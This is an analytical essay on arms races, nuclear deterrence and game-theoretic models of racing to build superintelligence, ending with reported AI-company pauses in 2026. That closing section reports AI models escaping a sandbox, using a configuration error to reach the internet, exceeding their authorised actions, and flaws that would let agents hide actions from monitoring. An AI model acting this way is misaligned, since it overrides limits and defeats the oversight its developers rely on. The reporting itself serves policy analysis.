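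| 1866–1870 | France rearmed after Prussia defeated Austria | Generals on both sides thought the moment was good | War in 1870 |
| 1887–1893 | France and Russia built up their forces against Germany | German generals increasingly doubted that they could win quickly | A balance with larger armies |
| 1910–1914 | Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan | Germany thought its position was still strong but would soon worsen | War in 1914 |

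Before 1870, France issued a million new rifles that were better than Prussia's, but its parliament and generals resisted a larger conscript army. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, thought it better to fight before the French had more men and newer weapons. The French war minister, Edmond Leboeuf, believed his own army was ready and feared that parliament would soon cut its budget. His army was far from ready, and German troops outnumbered the French two to one in the opening battles.

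This war does not fit Powell's condition neatly. In his model, both sides agree on the odds of winning, but in 1870 both were optimistic. Each also expected its position to get worse, and they can't both have been right. Mistakes about relative strength seem to have mattered as much as any real shift in power.

The arms race of the late 1880s began in much the same way. Russia raised its garrison in Poland from 227,000 men in 1883 to 610,000 in 1893, and the German army's budget doubled in about seven years. Moltke wanted to attack Russia in 1887, but the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, overruled him with the emperor's support, arguing that rearmament could keep the peace.

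Military conditions helped Bismarck. New French fortresses seemed to rule out another quick invasion, and the German general staff increasingly doubted that it could beat Russia quickly. In the model's terms, an attack had become less likely to succeed and would take more resources. Political tension then eased too. The Balkans had no major crisis for two decades after 1887, and Russia directed much of its new military spending towards Asia.

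After 1910, each crisis came sooner than the last and prompted more military preparation. The six great powers raised their military spending by about 50 percent between 1908 and 1913. Russia and France agreed on new railways that would bring Russian troops to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917 or 1918, and in July 1914 the Russian parliament approved a large expansion of the army. Germany could not easily keep up, because it had paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax and another round would have been politically difficult. Its generals told the government that the army was ready now and would be at a disadvantage within a few years.

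Stevenson concludes that an arms race is most dangerous when one side is about to overtake the other. The three races support this, but they also show that a state can choose not to attack at such a moment. The shift in power behind the war of 1914 was larger and better founded than the one behind the war of 1870. Germany had similar fears in the 1880s, but an attack had poorer prospects and Bismarck, the chancellor, refused to launch one. Three cases, all involving Germany, are too few to show how much Bismarck mattered compared with the fortresses. Stevenson considers the race before 1914 necessary for the war but not enough to explain it. In the spring of 1914, German leaders were still considering building more railways and fortresses instead of going to war.

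### Why nuclear arsenals grew so large

Preventive war makes sense only if the declining state would lose more from the shift in power than from fighting. In Powell's model, if war destroys 20 percent of the prize and both states care almost as much about the future as the present, a fall of 25 percentage points in one state's chance of winning is enough to cause a war. If war destroys half the prize, even a fall of 100 points is not enough. Two states that can destroy each other should therefore be safe from preventive war.

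Nuclear rivals should also need few weapons. In Hoffman's model of armed peace, two equal rivals for a prize of 100 each buy 17.5 units of arms if war would destroy 30 percent of the prize, but only 0.25 units if war would destroy 99 percent. But the United States had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads in 1967, and the Soviet Union had around 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

Hoffman's model leaves out disarming attacks. War destroys both sides only if the victim of a first strike can still hit back. Suppose a state wants 50 warheads to survive any attack. If the enemy can destroy 90 percent of its force, it needs 500. If more accurate missiles let the enemy destroy 95 percent, it needs 1,000. The enemy can't tell whether the extra 500 are for retaliation or a first strike, so it may add more as well. Each side can thus fear losing its deterrent even if neither intends to attack.

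Missiles that carry several warheads increase the danger of a first strike, because one missile can destroy several others in their silos. Submarines reduce the danger because an attacker can't destroy them if it can't find them, so a fairly small number can deter an attack. The superpowers had plenty of submarines but kept building other weapons, so fear of a first strike can't fully explain the buildup. They also wanted to protect allies, and their armed services competed for money and missions.

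Powell uses an example from the early Cold War to illustrate how deterrence might cost more than a war. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Eisenhower did not attack, and both countries built up their arsenals.

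Deterrence also depends on leaders knowing whether an attack has begun. In November 1979, a training exercise that simulated a massive Soviet attack appeared on American warning screens as a real one. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Neither incident involved a decision to start a war, and the bargaining model does not account for such errors.

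The absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence that deterrence is safe than it may seem. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the two superpowers would still have had a 66 percent chance of getting from 1949 to 1991 without one. At 2 percent a year, the chance would have been 43 percent. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a similar point about the superpowers' many proxy wars, none of which grew into a direct war between them. They credit crisis management, which sometimes barely succeeded and which relied on direct communication and on having hours to decide. They worry that AI will shorten that time.

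### Nuclear limits in late 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August.

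Russia says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The United States did not want to limit itself while China was expanding its arsenal, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. Some older agreements remain in force, such as one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental war, but they do not limit the number of weapons.

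China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit, while Washington wants China included from the start. Three rivals are also harder to satisfy than two, who can agree on equal numbers. Three cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined unless they all have none.

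Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timeline, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) says China gained by avoiding a commitment to three-way negotiations.

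At the end of 2026, no treaty limits the size of any of the three arsenals. Losing inspections may matter as much as losing the limits. A government that knows less about its rival's forces has more reason to plan for the worst, and so to buy more weapons.

### Would a race to superintelligence invite an attack?

In November 2024, a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI as capable as people. Supporters of a race to develop AI go further and want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing is also a case against it, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, America's rivals have a strong reason to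 stop the project before it succeeds.

Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it removed that power's ability to retaliate and arrived too suddenly for rivals to develop their own. In that case, China or Russia might see an American project as a threat to their survival and attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would have these effects should also expect an attack, though they do not claim that it would have them.

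In the earlier example, suppose the declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning now but would have none once its rival had superintelligence. Waiting is then worth at most 19, compared with 50 for a limited war now, so the temptation to attack could be strong. If the state expected a nuclear exchange to leave it with nothing, it would still prefer to attack as long as it put the risk of escalation below 62 percent. If it counted a nuclear exchange as a loss of 100, that threshold would fall to about 21 percent. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe they can keep such a war limited.

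Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. A rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, might not know about the project, or might expect to win the race itself. They think a project this large is unlikely to stay secret. The third exception seems important at present because China is perhaps two to eight months behind, so its leaders may prefer to keep competing. This would make an attack less likely, but only because neither side could be sure of winning.

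The two also describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Each state would rather that neither built superintelligence, but will build it if it expects the other to. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each would build it whatever the other did. If they are right, a reliable way to check that the other side is holding back could be enough to stop the race. They think such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian uses of AI. Their argument is weaker if a government believes it can win, control the system and avoid an attack, because it would then prefer racing to mutual restraint.

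### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper argues that states can already do much of this, so the task is to make the threat more stable.

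Critics object that nobody knows where the red line would be. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves in many small steps. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which a rising state makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a war, until it has gained a great deal. A developer could similarly let AI take over a little more of its research each month. Defenders of the proposal can answer that governments could ban something specific, such as AI research that runs without people, though this helps only if both governments accept the same definition. They can also answer that nuclear deterrence has worked with vague red lines.

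Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can see a rival cross it. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better algorithm. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro show in a model that the threat of attack can prevent a dangerous build-up if the other side can see the build-up happening. When it can't, a state may be tempted to build in secret, and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which the invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections to help rivals see each other's progress. Spying could also help, since large companies are hard to protect from it. But if developers respond to spying with more secrecy, mistaken attacks become more likely.

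The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. A government whose data centres are attacked might respond in kind or strike something else. Many data centres also serve hospitals, banks and other customers unconnected with superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree in advance on what each level of sabotage means, and that they build large data centres far from cities. Supporters add that if a race would lead to sabotage anyway, it is safer to have rules for it. This argument is persuasive only if governments would attack even without the policy, because otherwise the policy creates the danger it is meant to manage.

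Sabotage may also gain only a little time. Nuclear retaliation destroys a country, whereas a damaged training run can often restart from a stored copy on other chips. The victim would then have good reason to spread out, bury or hide its computers. Protecting nuclear weapons in these ways makes deterrence more stable because neither side can disarm the other, but protecting data centres makes it less stable because the threat of sabotage works only while they remain easy to hit.

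## When the competition itself could harm every rival

Even without an attack, a developer in a hurry could cause a disaster by deploying an AI system that it cannot control, and the harm would also reach rivals who had taken more care. Early modern rulers faced nothing comparable, since a badly cast cannon might kill its own crew but could not ruin both kingdoms.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this danger from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety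 level and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins one time in *n*. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/μ points, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it would have won anyway, it now runs one more point of risk. The gain and the cost balance when

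*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make everyone more careless, because a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and with more teams it wins less often.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a maximum capability of 2.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
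|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has to gamble to win. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety to stay ahead of the second strongest, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

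Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know one another's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can slightly lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Enmity in this model also depends on how bad the disaster is. If a win is worth 100, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −100, enmity is 100/200, or 0.5. If the disaster is instead worth −500, enmity falls to 100/600, or about 0.17, and even five teams that know nothing about any team's capability choose full safety. A worse disaster makes the teams more careful because each can lower the risk through its own choices.

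### Waiting to understand a weapon

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned his colleagues that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry still remained when the United States tested the first bomb in 1945. The United States had pursued the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses this story to introduce a model of such decisions. In the model, two states learn about a new technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both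 states.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits, and above 20 percent, the leader waits too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy it, making a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the danger, because both states would already be deploying the most powerful version.

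Reducing enmity between the rivals never raises the risk, but the effect of a gap between them depends on how far behind the laggard is and how much it fears losing. The laggard gives up if it has little chance of winning or could accept its rival's victory. But if it has a real chance and dreads defeat, it will deploy something it barely understands. In that case, catching up reduces the danger because the laggard can compete with a version it understands better.

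This matters for American policy towards China, which is only months behind. If enmity is high, keeping China slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up, though the model is too simple to show at what point this becomes true.

### When the shared loss cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may not slow a race. Suppose an AI system is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10 and goes safely 80 percent of the time. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state 500. A state that deploys first can expect

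0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30.

If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −0.2 × 500, or −100. Both states would prefer that neither deployed, which would leave each at 0. But a state that is sure its rival will deploy does better by going first. If each state would lose 1,000 in the disaster, it could expect −130 from going first and −200 from waiting, so going first would still be better by 70.

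In general, let *P* be the prize, *b* the cost of deployment, π the chance that it goes safely and *D* the loss to each state in a disaster. The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Going first is better whenever

*P* > *b*/π,

which is 12.5 in the example, however large *D* is. A state with no rival would deploy only if the prize exceeded (*b* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, or 137.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens the region. If *D* is 1,000, it extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

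Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't strike either. The loss from a nuclear war counts only against attacking, so the more destructive the war would be, the less attractive an attack becomes.

The cancellation works only if the risk is the same whether a state goes first or holds back. In the table, the state itself would deploy with a 20 percent risk, and the figures show how much it gains or loses by going first.

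| What the rival does if the state holds back | Disaster costs each state 500 | Disaster costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys with a 30% risk | +120 | +170 |
| Deploys with a 20% risk | +70 | +70 |
| Deploys with a 10% risk | +20 | −30 |
| Also holds back | −30 | −130 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the second. In the first row, the state believes that it is more careful than its rival, so a worse disaster gives it more reason to hurry. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in Dario Amodei's, Elon Musk's and Sam Altman's justifications for their companies. Each rival may believe that it is the most careful, but at most one of them can be right.

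In the last two rows, the state's restraint lowers the total risk, and the prospect of a worse disaster does deter it. A rival that nobody is chasing might spend more time on safety or stop as well. Restraint can also help after the rival has deployed. If a second system brought an independent 20 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 20 to 36 percent, and the state could prevent that increase by not deploying.

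Tan acknowledges that in another model, by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, mutual restraint is stable when the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes rivals who have not yet started to race, and that once a race is under way, each has to expect the other to keep racing. That last claim is an assumption about the rival and does not follow from the mathematics.

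### Penalties and shared prizes

One of Tan's two remedies is a penalty that only the deployer pays, and only if a disaster occurs. In the example, a penalty of 350 would cancel the advantage of 70 from going first, because the deployer would pay it 20 percent of the time. To prevent every deployment that would give the two states a combined expected loss, the penalty has to be 1,000, twice what each would lose in a disaster.

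Nobody could pay a penalty of twice the cost of a global disaster, and there might be nobody left to collect it. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. They would lose the deposit whether or not a disaster followed, whereas his formula charges the penalty only after one. Because the loss would be certain, a deposit of 70 would be enough in the example.

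The other remedy is to share the prize. If the second state received 44 of the 100, neither would gain by going first. The two remedies can also be combined. If the second state receives a quarter of the prize, the penalty needed after a disaster falls from 350 to 150.

A government can impose deposits on companies under its laws, but no authority can impose them on both the United States and China. If the two countries promised to share the prize, they would face the commitment problem that Powell describes.

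### When restraint serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, each of two states either races to build superintelligence or pauses. A state that wins by racing causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that wins after pausing causes none. Racing improves a state's odds of winning. But a state that pauses alone still lowers the total risk of disaster a little, from 15 to about 12 percent when the two states are equal, because it may win anyway.

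The table applies the paper's formulas to a prize of 100, assuming that the loser gets nothing and that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the last column, the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Loss to each state in a disaster | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Both race | Both race |
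| 300 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 500 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 1,000 | Both pause | Both pause |

Where equal states may either race or pause, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. When the loss is 500, having a clear leader removes this dilemma, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. Greater uncertainty also helps. If the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles, equal states may both pause once the loss exceeds about 76, instead of about 160.

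The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people now take the danger more seriously, and it cites opinion polls, open letters and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. These are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought it could win. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. In the model, each state chooses only once, so neither can break a pause later or respond if the other does.

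*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. In the paper, two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of their top speed. There is no danger as long as the best model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both firms' profits.

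Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 4 percent, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up half of the 6 percent net growth, or 3 percent a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of its own 10 percent, or 5 percent. In the simplest version, where the yearly risk beyond the safe limit is constant, these two numbers determine what happens:

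- Below 3 percent, lasting restraint is not stable and the firms race.
- Between 3 and 5 percent, racing and restraint are both stable.
- Above 5 percent, restraint is stable and an unconditional race is not.

The two limits are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α is the effect of a firm's own progress and β is the effect of its rival's. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety research moved at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the limits would be 1.2 and 2 percent.

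Firms that count only their own lost profits may accept a much higher risk of disaster when the market is growing fast. If full-speed development tripled a firm's profit every year, with everything else in proportion, the firms would race if the chance of disaster were below about 28 percent a year, and might still race if it were between 28 and 42 percent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint becomes easier if firms also care about the harm to everyone else.

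In the middle range, two firms can keep to a safe pace if each threatens to race permanently once the other exceeds it. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, including with unreleased models. In the example, with future profits discounted at 10 percent a year and a disaster risk of 3.2 percent, the firms keep to the safe pace only if hidden progress would be discovered within about 18 months. At a risk of 4 percent, they would keep to it even if discovery took nine years.

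Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's progress usually makes a race more dangerous, but in this model it helps. In the older model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to decide when to gamble. Firms that can react over time can also use it to check that their rival is still holding back. Tan expects both effects. Good monitoring would reduce the pressure early in a race, because a leader could see that it had time for safety work. Near the end, though, a laggard might see that it was about to lose and deploy too soon.

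The three recent models differ mostly in what they assume happens when one side slows down. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, at the same risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the careful state may still win, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival may slow down too. Which model is most realistic depends partly on whether developers can see one another's unreleased models, and on whether a few more months of safety work would make a system much safer. If the extra work would add little safety, slowing down gains little even when both sides do it. The answer also depends on the value of second place, since the sides in Tan's model have little reason to race if it is worth nearly as much as first.

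### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The models would lead us to expect this, since a company without such a lead risks more by stopping.

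OpenAI paused frontier training twice after its own systems got out of control. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after cutting off internet access and setting teams of AI agents to look for ways out, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

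Three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

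Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement on the same subject.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving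 capabilities to safety, security and similar work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay.

Amodei also proposed a federal law, because he thinks voluntary measures will not bind everyone. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. The outline in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

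Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, will do little to slow a race unless it leads to penalties or a shared prize, because it only makes the shared loss look larger. OpenAI's pauses seem to conflict with this prediction, since the company slowed down at least briefly after much smaller accidents. But an escaped model also threatens its developer with lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. These losses fall mostly on the developer, so they don't cancel out between rivals as a shared loss would. The pauses may therefore show that private liability slows developers down, without showing that fear of a common disaster does.

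The companies also gave up fairly little by pausing. OpenAI's second pause lasted less than a month, and six weeks is slightly less than the average time between changes at the top of Epoch AI's index. When Anthropic isn't using chips for training, it can still earn money by using them to serve more customers. It announced the delay shortly after its public offering, when it had less need to impress new investors. A company might accept delays like these but refuse one that would make it lose its place at the frontier.

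Amodei's request for a law fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm would gain if both slowed down but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. An established company might also request such a law to impose rules its smaller competitors could not afford, as critics of government intervention have warned. The request is therefore poor evidence of either motive. An American law would bind OpenAI and Google but would not stop Chinese developers from training new models.

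Anthropic may face a harder test in January. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. If it does so while its competitors keep training, it will give up considerably more than it has so far.
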